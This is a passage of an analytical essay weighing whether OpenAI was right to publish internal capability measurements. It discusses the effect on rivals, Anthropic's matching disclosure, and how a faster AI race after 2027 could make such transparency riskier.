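The estimate of the wait for other readers has the best support. The speed-up and the increase in the chance of agreed limits are guesses, and a plausible change in either would reverse the conclusion about whether to publish. Some people think this kind of disclosure speeds rivals up by close to zero because they are already moving as fast as they can. Others think rivals can use internal figures to choose the right research and raise money. A laboratory's budget records from before and after 22 November could help settle this, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

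On the evidence available in early December, OpenAI was probably right to publish. Its chart revealed no method, its closest competitors had similar measurements, and one of them, Anthropic, responded by releasing its own. Anthropic's response also shows that publication can make laboratories collectively more open about measurements even while they become more secretive about methods.

The decision whether to publish could be different a year later. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If a laboratory with slightly better models could then use them to pull further ahead, the race would become more decisive. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, telling competitors where everyone stands becomes the most dangerous choice under those conditions.
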